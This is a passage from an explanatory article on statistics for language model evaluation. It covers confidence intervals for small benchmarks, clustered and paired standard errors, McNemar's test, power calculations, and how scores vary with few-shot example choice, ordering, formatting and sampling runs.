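| score − *p* | ≤ 1.96 √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval. With *k* items right and *z* = 1.96, they are

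( *k* + *z*²/2 ) / ( *n* + *z*² ) ± ( *z* / ( *n* + *z*² ) ) √( *k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4 )

Since *z*² is about 3.84, the centre of the interval is roughly the score the model would get with two more right answers and two more wrong ones. This moves the centre towards 50%, and the shift is larger when there are fewer items. For 27 of 40, the centre is 28.92/43.84 = 66.0% and the half-width is 13.9 points, which gives an interval of 52–80%.

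A Bayesian calculation arrives at nearly the same place. Suppose that before the test every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally plausible. After *k* right answers out of *n*, the plausibility of an accuracy *p* is proportional to *pᵏ*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ⁻ᵏ*. Scaled so that the total is 1, this curve is a standard distribution:

Beta( *k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1 )

For a score of 27 out of 40, the distribution is Beta(28, 14). Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end leaves the 95% interval. Given the starting assumption, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. People often wrongly interpret ordinary confidence intervals in this way.

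| Result | Usual formula | Wilson | Beta posterior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 of 40 | 40–70% | 40–69% | 40–69% |
| 27 of 40 | 53–82% | 52–80% | 52–80% |
| 19 of 20 | 85–105% | 76–99% | 76–99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 84–100% | 84–100% |

Each of the two prompts in the hypothetical experiment has an interval nearly 30 points wide. The baseline's interval includes 50%, so its 22 right answers are compatible with guessing. The new prompt's interval only just excludes 50%. The two intervals overlap a good deal, but this doesn't settle whether the new prompt is better, because the model answered the same items with both prompts and a test of the difference should take that pairing into account.

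Two other intervals are common. Agresti and Coull's version adds two right and two wrong answers, then applies the usual formula. It is easy to calculate by hand and also gives 52–80% for 27 of 40, but it can still exceed 100%. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for independent items but is wider, here 51–81%.

With 40 items, the interval is wide whichever formula is used. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026), if the true accuracy is 80%, it takes about 61 items to get a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 percentage points, and about 245 to get one of plus or minus 5.

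### How often the intervals contain the true value

The case against the usual formula for language model benchmarks comes mainly from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, where CLT stands for the central limit theorem. A real model's true accuracy is unknown, so they simulated benchmarks with known accuracies. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%. For each one they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), for a total of 80,000 sets. They then built intervals by each method and counted how many contained the true accuracy.

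With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller sets. The 92.5% is an average over all accuracies, including the middling ones for which the formula works fairly well. Anglin looked at particular accuracies between 50% and 95%, with 10 to 250 cases. At high accuracies and fewer than 50 cases, coverage was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less.

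The bootstrap did not solve the problem. This popular method draws items at random from the results, with repeats allowed, recalculates the score thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the recalculated scores as the interval. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per set and still found coverage well below the stated level. However many resamples are drawn, they can't include the wrong answers that a different set of items would have produced. If all 20 answers are right, every resample consists of 20 right answers, and the interval again has no width.

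Wilson and Beta intervals came close to the stated coverage at all four sizes. The test somewhat favored the Beta intervals, because the simulated accuracies followed the same flat distribution that the method assumes. When Bowyer and colleagues instead generated accuracies clustered around a particular value, the Beta intervals were wider than necessary, though the excess shrank fairly quickly as the number of items grew. Wilson intervals are also only approximate. With a true accuracy of 95% and 20 items, they contain the true value in about 92% of repetitions, compared with the 64% calculated above for the usual formula.

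The same failures occur on real benchmarks. Bowyer and colleagues computed intervals for a 20-item tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain. The benchmark gives a model 26 tools, each of which types one letter, and asks it to spell out strings. For some models the usual interval had zero width, and for others it extended beyond the possible range of scores. Both failures also occurred on AIME 2025 II, which has 15 problems.

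Later work supports the recommendation. Arawjo ran simulations for 15 to 100 items, using both artificial data and samples from large real benchmarks. Based on the results, Arawjo chose the Wilson interval as the default for a single right-or-wrong score and strongly advised against the bootstrap below 100 items. Arawjo's software prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items. By contrast, *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer, describes Wilson coverage as close to nominal with as few as three attempts. Both positions are defensible, because an interval from so few attempts can be valid but so wide that it is almost useless. For example, three successes in three attempts give a Wilson interval of 44–100%.

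### The argument for the simpler formula

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) makes the best-known case for the usual formula. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, proposes that evaluators routinely print the standard error in brackets beneath each score, along with the number of questions. Readers who want an interval can add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. The approach also works for scores that allow partial credit or otherwise aren't just right or wrong, and it extends to grouped items and differences between models. Miller regards the bootstrap as unnecessary in ordinary cases because the central limit theorem applies to any benchmark with a large number of questions.

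The last condition explains most of the disagreement. The same paper uses a worked example to suggest that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions. At that size the formulas give nearly the same interval. Even with 450 of 500 right, the usual interval is 87.4–92.6% and Wilson's is 87.1–92.3%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the simple method suffices when its assumptions hold, but reply that the alternatives are just as easy to run, do no worse on large benchmarks and do much better on small ones. They also doubt that anyone can say in advance how many items are enough, since that depends on the situation, and they deliberately avoid naming a cutoff.

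For a single right-or-wrong score this reply seems convincing, because switching to Wilson takes one line of code. But for the two scores in the hypothetical experiment, the choice of formula moves each end of the interval by two points or less. The choice matters a good deal when a model gets nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong, which is common on small, hard benchmarks and on old ones that current models have almost solved. Reporting the usual interval for 27 of 40 is a much smaller mistake than reporting 67.5% with no interval.

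### Items that come in groups

These formulas all assume the items are independent. Many benchmarks break this assumption because they include several questions about one passage, translations of one problem into several languages, or copies of one template filled with different names and numbers. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss most of the questions about it, so a fifth question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new one.

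How much less depends on the size of the groups and on how alike the results within a group are. If each group has *B* items, the variance of the score is larger than the binomial formula implies by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*B* − 1)

Here *ρ* is the share of the total variance in item scores that comes from differences between groups. The effective sample size is the number of items divided by the design effect. Suppose the 40 items of the hypothetical benchmark consist of five questions on each of eight articles. If *ρ* is 0, the questions behave like 40 independent items. If *ρ* is 1, the model gets each article's questions all right or all wrong, so the effective sample size is only eight. A value of 0.25 gives a design effect of 2 and an effective sample size of 20.

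Miller recommends a calculation that doesn't require *ρ*, the clustered standard error. For each group, take the number of right answers minus the number expected from the overall score. Square these differences, add them up, take the square root and divide by the number of items:

SE(clustered) = (1/*n*) √( Σ ( right in group − expected in group )² )

Suppose the new prompt's 27 right answers are spread over the eight articles as 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1. The expected number per article is 3.375, the squared differences add up to 17.9, and the clustered standard error is 10.6 points, compared with 7.4 from the ordinary formula. The square of the ratio of these standard errors is the design effect, which is about 2, so the 40 items give about as much precision as 20 independent ones.

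Real benchmarks vary widely in this respect. Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three of them. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Equivalent independent questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
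| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |
| MGSM (each problem in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, but its score is much less precise. The number of questions per passage explains part of the difference, and the rest must come from how strongly results within the same passage are correlated.

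With only a handful of groups, the clustered standard error is unreliable because it estimates the variation between groups from very few of them. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped benchmarks and found that, on small sets, intervals based on it still contained the true accuracy less often than stated. The only method they compared that avoided this problem at every size was a Bayesian model in which each group's accuracy varies around the overall accuracy. They knew of no convenient non-Bayesian alternative.

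Anglin has since tested one, for sets of texts in which each person wrote several. It puts the effective sample size into the Wilson formula after reducing it further to allow for the small number of groups:

*n*\* = effective sample size × (1.96 / *t*)²

The value of *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution and grows as the number of groups falls. In simulations with 5 to 50 people, Wilson and Agresti–Coull intervals with this adjustment stayed close to 95% coverage. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the Agresti–Coull interval covered the true value 93.0% of the time without the extra reduction and 94.7% with it. Anglin simulated only 90% accuracy and one moderate degree of similarity within groups, so the result may not carry over to every benchmark.

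For eight articles, *t* is 2.36, which cuts the hypothetical benchmark's effective sample size from 20 to about 14. The Wilson interval for the new prompt widens from 52–80% to 41–86%, and now includes the 50% expected from guessing. Readers can't tell this from "27 of 40" alone, which is a good reason to print the number of groups next to the number of items, as Miller suggests.

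## Comparing two methods and deciding how many items are needed

In the hypothetical experiment, the gain between the two prompts is more stable than their overlapping intervals imply. Both scores tend to rise on an easier set of items and fall on a harder one, so the overlap does not show that the gain is just noise. Measuring the gain's uncertainty requires the item-by-item results.

### How pairing removes shared difficulty

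Checking whether two methods' 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference, even when the methods answer separate lists of items. If each score has a standard error of SE, the intervals stop overlapping once the scores are 3.92 × SE apart. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so a gap of 2.77 × SE is enough for significance at the 5% level.

With a shared list, a paired comparison does better still. Suppose the 40 items split like this:

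| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New prompt right | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| New prompt wrong | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

Each item scores +1 if the model answers it correctly only with the new prompt, −1 if only with the baseline, and 0 if the answers are both right or both wrong. With 8 items at +1 and 3 at −1 out of 40, the average score is (8 − 3)/40 = 0.125, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. Difficulty that affects both prompts equally cancels out in this score.

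Let *d* be the disagreement rate, here 11/40 or 27.5%, and *g* the gain. The squared item differences average *d*, so their variance is *d* − *g*², and

SE(gain) = √( ( *d* − *g*² ) / *n* )

This comes to 8.1 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give 10.8. To get the same precision from separate lists, the group would need 72 items per prompt.

Pairing helps more when two systems behave alike. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models that are each right about half the time and disagree on 10% of items. Ignoring the pairing in this case makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large. The paper also tests a version of Llama 3.1 8B that stores some intermediate results less precisely. It scored 0.79 points lower than the original over 25,282 items. A paired test clearly detected this drop, which would not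 have been clear from separate error bars.

Published papers rarely include item-by-item results. When they are missing, Wang offers a rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score when each model answers each question once. The rule works here, since the two single scores have standard errors of 7.4 and 7.9 points.

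### McNemar's test on eleven disagreements

The standard test for this kind of table dates from 1947, when the statistician McNemar noted that only the disagreements matter. If the two prompts are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The new prompt won 8 of 11. The chance of 8 or more heads in 11 tosses is

(165 + 55 + 11 + 1) / 2¹¹ = 232 / 2,048 = 0.113

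Doubling this probability, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the baseline's favour, gives a two-sided *p*-value of about 0.23. If the prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about 23% of experiments with 11 disagreements. Researchers usually call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, which would require a split of at least 10 to 1 here.

The same five-item lead could have come from other splits:

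| Only new prompt right | Only baseline right | Exact two-sided *p* | Rough 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | +2 to +23 points |
| 8 | 3 | 0.23 | −3 to +28 points |
| 15 | 10 | 0.42 | −12 to +37 points |

Even five wins and no losses falls short of significance, because the exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction.

The exact test is conservative. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. For 8 against 3 it gives 0.15. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test, which would give 0.11, because they only want to know whether a model has become worse. A group testing a new few-shot method could use a one-sided test only if it had committed to one before seeing the results,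 and the two-sided test is the safer default.

A difference between methods is much easier to detect on a large benchmark. *IRC-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can work out from context which entity a first-person reminiscence refers to. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 35.1% to 41.1%. The model got 400 items right that it had missed without the examples, and missed 120 that it had got right, giving a *p*-value far below 0.001. But the result changed on only about 11% of items. At that rate, a 40-item benchmark would have four or five changes, usually too few for the exact test to reach significance even if they all went the same way.

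### An interval for the gain, and when to use a Bayesian one

A *p*-value doesn't show how large the gain might be, so an interval is more useful. The usual one is the gain plus or minus 1.96 paired standard errors, here 12.5 ± 15.8, or about −3 to +28 points. The new method might be slightly worse or much better than the old one.

This formula is unreliable when the two prompts disagree on only a few items. With five wins and no losses, the interval excludes zero even though the exact test is not significant. If both prompts got the same items right, the interval would have zero width. Bowyer and colleagues simulated pairs of models answering the same 3 to 100 questions and found that all the non-Bayesian intervals they tried contained the true difference too rarely on small sets. They recommend a Bayesian model that accounts for the pairing.

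A simple Bayesian analysis of the example first treats every combination of probabilities for the table's four cells as equally plausible. Given the 40 results, the new prompt has a 93% probability of being better, and the 95% interval for the gain is about −4 to +27 points. Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate statistical model, which assumes that questions that are hard for one language model tend to be hard for the other.

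The 93% and the *p*-value of 0.23 come from the same eleven disagreements, although the 93% sounds more encouraging. The 93% also depends on the starting assumption, under which gaps of 30 points between two prompts are not unusual. Someone who expects most prompt changes to matter little would get a lower probability and a smaller estimated gain. Bowyer and colleagues use flat assumptions because stronger ones can be arbitrary, though stronger assumptions can also narrow the interval.

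The Bayesian version is better when a benchmark has fewer than about a hundred items, when disagreements are rare, or when a team choosing a prompt wants a probability. With several hundred items and plenty of disagreements, the simple interval should be good enough.

### How many items a paired test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size when the gain is real. Researchers often aim for 80%. The required number of items follows from two facts about the measured gain:

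1. If there is no true gain, the measured gain has a standard error of √( *d*/*n* ). The test calls it significant when it exceeds 1.96 times that amount.
2. If the true gain is *δ*, measured gains centre on *δ* with a standard error of √( ( *d* − *δ*² )/*n* ). For 80% of them to exceed the threshold, the threshold must lie 0.84 of these standard errors below *δ*.

Together these give

*δ* = 1.96 √( *d*/*n* ) + 0.84 √( ( *d* − *δ*² )/*n* )

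and solving for *n* gives

*n* = ( ( 1.96 √*d* + 0.84 √( *d* − *δ*² ) ) / *δ* )²

For a disagreement rate of 27.5% and a true gain of 12.5 points, *n* is about 136. Other cases look like this:

| True gain | Items needed if the methods disagree on 10% | Items needed if they disagree on 27.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5 points | impossible | 136 |
| 5 points | about 310 | about 860 |
| 2 points | about 1,960 | about 5,400 |

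The gain can't exceed the disagreement rate, which is why one case is impossible. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of items needed. For a given gain, more disagreement also means more items are needed, because the extra wins and losses cancel out and add only noise.

With 40 items, a measured gain has to exceed about 16 points to be significant. If the true gain is 12.5 points, the chance of a significant result is roughly one in three. With the exact version of McNemar's test, which is stricter, the chance is a little over one in five. If the true gain is 5 points, the approximate formula gives a 9% chance.

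The calculation needs a disagreement rate and a gain before the test is run. Researchers can estimate the rate from validation data. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) found that disagreement rates on the validation and test sets were almost perfectly correlated for 144 models submitted to SQuAD 2.0, a reading benchmark. The gain should be the smallest one worth claiming. Using an experiment's measured gain to judge that same experiment only restates its *p*-value, and Card and colleagues advise against it. The figure of 136 is therefore useful for planning a new test if the group hopes to find a 12.5-point gain.

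All these counts assume independent items. If the benchmark has several questions per article, the paired standard error needs the same correction for grouped items as the standard error of a single score. A design effect of 2 would raise 136 items to 272. The design effect must be calculated from the item differences, and it may be smaller than the one for either score because the difficulty of an article that is hard for both prompts partly cancels out.

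### Why significant results from small tests overstate the gain

In the exact test, a method's net lead must be at least six items to be significant, however long the benchmark is. On 40 items, that is 15 points. Suppose a new way of choosing examples really adds 5 points. Most 40-item experiments will miss the gain, and any that find a significant gain will report at least three times the true value. By the approximate formula, about one significant result in twenty would favour the worse prompt.

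Card and colleagues simulated a less extreme case, in which the benchmark has 500 items, the true gain is 2 points, and the two models agree on 90% of items. Only the new model is right on 6% of items, and only the old one on 4%. Only about a quarter of the simulated tests were significant, and those overstated the gain by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 items, close to 80% of the tests were significant, and those overstated the gain by a factor of 1.1 on average.

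A significant result from a small test deserves less trust than one with the same *p*-value from a large test, especially if papers with insignificant results tend to go unpublished. A reader who sees a 20-point gain on 40 items should expect a smaller gain on another 40, even if the researchers tried only one method. If they tried many and reported the best, the expected drop is larger.

### Underpowered tests in language processing

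The same paper by Card and colleagues was a survey of how common this problem was in research on language processing in 2020. One part of it covered GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that was then a standard way to compare models. For each task they estimated the smallest gain over the best existing model that a test would detect with 80% power, and compared it with the average gain in papers that claimed an improvement. Some of the results, in percentage points:

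| Task | Test items | Smallest gain detectable with 80% power | Average claimed gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 | 1.31 |

The three smallest test sets were too small to reliably detect the typical claimed gain, and Card and colleagues suggested retiring two of them, MRPC and SST-2, for comparing methods. They estimated that only 46% of the published experiments claiming improvements had adequate power and that about 51% of the gains would have been significant. They used regressions to estimate these figures because most papers reported neither significance tests nor item-by-item results.

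The models in that survey are obsolete, but the arithmetic hasn't changed, and few-shot papers still use benchmarks much smaller than MRPC. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these tests, suggests that the habit persists. It re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

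### What 50 or 100 items can rank

Some researchers save computation by testing models on a micro-benchmark, a few dozen items meant to stand in for thousands. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how well such subsets preserve the ranking of two models. They used the *minimum detectable ability difference*, the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which the subset ranks the better model first at least 80% of the time.

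They compared random subsets with several selection methods, using stored results from hundreds of models. One method, Anchor Points, groups items on which models' confidence rises and falls together and picks the most central item of each group. Another, tinyBenchmarks, groups items with a statistical model of their difficulty. Selecting the items required full results from as many as 300 other models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, the minimum detectable differences in accuracy points were:

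| Items | Random choice | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

Each figure is uncertain by about a point. Careful selection helps most with very few items, but with ten items no method could reliably rank models less than 3.5 points apart. From about 250 items, choosing items at random was competitive, and at 1,000 items Anchor Points did worst. Among the instruction-tuned models with 8 billion weights that Yauney and colleagues examined, 51% of pairs differed by 5 points or less, too little for any 25-item subset to rank them reliably.

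These figures look much better than those from the power calculation above because the standard is looser. Putting the better model ahead 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while a significant result with 80% power requires about 2.8. At a disagreement rate of 27.5%, the looser standard requires a gap of 6.2 points with 50 items and 4.4 with 100, close to what Yauney and colleagues measured for random subsets. The stricter standard requires about 21 and 15 points.

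A team choosing between two prompts may need only 100 items if a wrong choice would do little harm, but 100 is far too few to support a claim of a 5-point gain. Selected subsets of items may not help with few-shot comparisons, because Yauney and colleagues chose and tested them on differences between models, and two prompts for the same model may differ on other items.

### When more items can't be had

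One option is to pool several tasks by adding up their wins and losses and running McNemar's test once on the totals. If the hypothetical method got the same 8-to-3 split on two further benchmarks, the total would be 24 to 9, with a two-sided *p*-value of 0.014. This would support a claim about the three tasks together, but not about any one of them. Tasks where the two methods disagree on more items also have more influence on the result.

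Kübler and colleagues compared pooling with Fisher's method, which combines the tasks' separate *p*-values, and with a test of whether the largest standardised change on any task is bigger than chance would produce. In their simulations, pooling worked best when a change affected all tasks, and the largest-change test worked best when it affected only one, with Fisher's method in between. They flag a model if any of the three tests is significant, which can raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to as much as 15%. Choosing the tasks and one test in advance is simpler.

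Graded scores provide more information per item. For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without written reasoning, Miller suggests scoring the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer instead of marking the answer right or wrong. In an idealised example with evenly spread difficulties, this removes two thirds of the variance of a single score. Where the model reasons in writing, researchers can average several answers to each item. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest gain detectable with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Wang found a similar benefit on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 problems. For a typical pair of models, the difference has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired one with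 averaged answers.

A permutation test can compare two methods on graded scores, which McNemar's test can't. It swaps the two methods' scores on a random selection of items, recalculates the gain, and repeats this thousands of times to estimate how often chance alone produces a gain as large as the observed one. A gain in a graded score doesn't always mean a gain in accuracy, so the claim has to specify which score improved. For example, if a model always gives its most probable answer, a prompt that raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9 doesn't change its accuracy, because the model already gave that answer at 0.6.

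A language model acting as judge may favour one system's style on every item. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding items leaves the error from this bias unchanged, and that only adding judges reduces it.

Researchers with limited computing time can skip items whose result never changes. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 questions that it always got right or always got wrong. Dropping them nearly halved the benchmark but kept most of the questions on which the model and two compressed versions of it disagreed. The difference in accuracy is larger on the remaining items than on the full set, so it can't be used as an estimate of the full-set difference. Using harder items doesn't remove the need for more of them. Wang argues that once models solve some of the hard problems, which ones they solve varies by chance, as on easier benchmarks.

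The hypothetical group's remaining option is to claim less and report, as a pilot result, that the new prompt gained eight items and lost three, that the 95% interval for the gain runs from −3 to +28 points, and that a test of about 136 items would be a reasonable next step. These results do not yet support the claim that "our method improves accuracy by 12.5 points." Even a significant result would apply only to these two prompts.

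### Why a missing gain doesn't show that there is none

The interval includes both zero and 25 points, so a *p*-value of 0.23 doesn't show that the two prompts are equally good. If the method really adds 12.5 points, about two thirds of 40-item experiments will fail to detect it.

Showing that two methods are practically the same requires a different test. The researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and can claim equivalence if the 90% interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction. In the hypothetical experiment, the 90% interval runs from about −1 to +26 points, so they could claim equivalence only if they regarded a 26-point difference as unimportant. With a margin of 5 points and a disagreement rate of 27.5%, they would need about 940 items to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence if the prompts really are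 equal.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, looked at how often published claims meet this standard. The claims were developers' statements that models compressed to use less memory were nearly as good as the originals. None of the 16 eligible sources had named a numerical margin in advance or released item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Two models with the same accuracy can also differ on individual items. Among 1,707 comparisons in public data, 145 showed identical accuracy before and after compression, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right.

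Singh also provides tables of the number of items needed, which give 1,855 for a margin of 2 points and a typical disagreement rate of 12%. That is about a quarter of what an unpaired test would need, but it seems too low for the stated 80% power. When the true difference is zero, the measured difference can exceed the limit in either direction, and allowing for both raises the figure to about 2,570.

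Few-shot research also includes claims of this kind. For instance, Cheng and colleagues found that examples mostly failed to help recent strong models. How strongly this result shows that examples no longer help depends on whether the interval for each comparison is narrow enough to rule out a gain that would matter.

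## Repeating the test over example draws, prompts and seeds

The five-item gain in the hypothetical experiment came from one random draw of baseline examples, one pool for the new method to choose from, and one run of each prompt. Repeating the experiment would change all three. If the gain varies a lot between repeats, a single result is weak evidence about the method, however many items the benchmark has.

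### How the variation arises

Different draws of examples give the model different information. One set of five film reviews may include sarcasm and mixed opinions while another has five obvious cases, and the sets may contain different numbers of positive reviews. Order matters because a language model processes its prompt from left to right, so each example affects how it processes the later ones. The instructions and layout are also part of the text that the model continues, so replacing a comma with a line break can change the probability of every possible answer.

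In reinforcement learning, the training seed affects which answers the model generates during training, and therefore which ones receive a reward, as well as the starting values and the order of the data.

Models that reason in writing usually *sample* their answers. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. A different token early in a long solution can change the final answer.

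### GPT-3 and the order of four examples

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights label film reviews as positive or negative, using ten random sets of four examples, each in every possible order. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. Neither using 16 examples nor using a larger GPT-3 reliably reduced the variation.

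Much of this came from two biases in how the model used the labels:

- *Majority-label bias* is a tendency to repeat the label that occurs most often in the prompt. A one-shot prompt contains only one label, which helps explain why a single example often lowered accuracy. On DBPedia, a task with 14 topics, it fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one.
- *Recency bias* is a tendency to repeat labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and one negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

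The model also favoured labels that are common words, predicting "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. These biases mostly shifted the model's threshold between labels, and it could still tell the cases apart. With one prompt, the model labelled too many reviews positive, but its accuracy would have been 94% if the threshold for that label had been 68% instead of 50%. Zhao and colleagues corrected the shift by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", and rescaling the probabilities so that all labels were equally likely for that input. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced but did not remove the variation between prompts.

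### How much sensitivity remains

Later models usually vary less, but the effect remains. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, including Gemma-3-27B and GPT-5-nano, on classification, maths and exam questions. For each task, the study drew ten sets of examples, put each set in ten orders, and scored every combination on the same 500 items. The average standard deviation was 2.25 points when the examples changed and 1.97 when only their order changed. A standard deviation of 2.25 means that two random draws differ by about 2.5 points on average, as much as many claimed improvements. Larger models within a family were usually steadier, but GPT-5-nano was no steadier than the average. Searching can find a good order, but it needed about 250 labelled cases, and the best order for one maths benchmark gave no advantage on another.

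The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested five small models with ten random sets of examples on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its intervals imply that the standard deviation between sets was about 0.2 points for Gemma 2 9B on one dataset and nearly 6 points for Llama 3.2 3B on another. In one-shot prompts, the label of the example made a significant difference on at least one dataset for every model except Mistral 7B. With five examples or fewer, Phi-4-mini performed very poorly on the three-label dataset, and in one-shot prompts it gave nearly every item the same label. With 15 examples it did about as well as Gemma, so testing it only with five would have led to the wrong conclusion about whether examples help it.

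Small changes of format can have larger effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, varied only the character between examples. Across 30 characters, the gap between the best and worst MMLU scores was 18 to 29 points for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". But the gap between best and worst grows with the number of options tried, and one bad option can account for most of it. GPT-4o averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8, so its "?" score was about four standard deviations below average. Naming the separator in the instructions reduced the problem, raising Qwen2.5-7B's score by 14.2 points.

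Strong reasoning models can be much steadier, at least on tasks they have nearly mastered. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them questions from the US law school admission test with three different instructions and no examples. On 1,037 questions, the scores of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 were equivalent within 2 points across the three instructions, though both models got about 98% right, which leaves little room for variation. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, scored 53%, 60% and 70% on a 77-question test but 63%, 62% and 63% on the 1,037 questions, so its apparent sensitivity to wording on the shorter test was probably chance variation.

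Running the same prompt again does not show how much its wording matters. *When Stability Fails* (2026), a study of models that pick out important genes from experimental results, found that two similar prompts could each produce nearly the same list on every run, yet produce lists that differed from each other. The prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so the model may have been right to treat them differently. Wording can also affect how models rank against each other. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of 20 models on 39 tasks in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the rankings.

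### Example draws and training seeds

In *A Closer Look at Few-Shot Crosslingual Transfer*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the examples from that of the training seed. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on a task in English, then trained it further on one example per label in another language. Accuracy varied by at most 1 or 2 points across 40 seeds when the examples stayed the same, but 40 different sets of examples with the same seed gave accuracies up to about 6 points apart on German product reviews and 10 points apart on Spanish news articles.

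Repeating only the training seed would have made these results look far more dependable than they were. The model is old and the experiment covered ordinary fine-tuning, so the ratio may not hold for reinforcement learning. The choice of examples mattered less as their number grew. On Russian news articles, the standard deviation between example sets fell from 4.3 points with one example per label to 1.2 with eight.

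### Repeated runs on competition maths

Tests of reasoning models on competition maths often use no examples in the prompt, so the variation between runs comes mainly from sampling the answers. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion weights 20 times each on AIME'24, AMC'23 and MATH500. AIME'24 has 30 problems and AMC'23 has 40, so a single problem changes a model's score by 3.3 or 2.5 percentage points, respectively.

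They report a standard deviation between runs of 5 to 15 points. The standard deviations in their main results table are smaller, mostly 2 to 9 points on the AIME and AMC sets, and a chart caption gives 15 as the upper limit for AIME'24. A typical value is therefore nearer 5 points, which is still equivalent to one or two problems. Averaging ten runs sharply reduced the variation, and they recommend at least ten for small benchmarks.

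Other settings moved scores by similar amounts. Changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters changed AIME'24 scores by up to 8. The limit on answer length also matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on a larger model's solutions, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Xu, Lan and colleagues' *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) reports 17.5% for the same model with a limit of 8,192, though other settings may also have differed. The paper's "AMC23" also seems to be a different set of problems. It reports that the model solved 72.3% of them within eight attempts, which is possible with 83 problems (60 solved) but not with 40.

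Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-tested published models under uniform conditions, with ten runs on the AIME and AMC sets and three on MATH500. Some of the results, in percent correct with the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | MATH500 | AMC'23 | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, before further training | 84.9 ± 0.3 | 71.5 ± 3.9 | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
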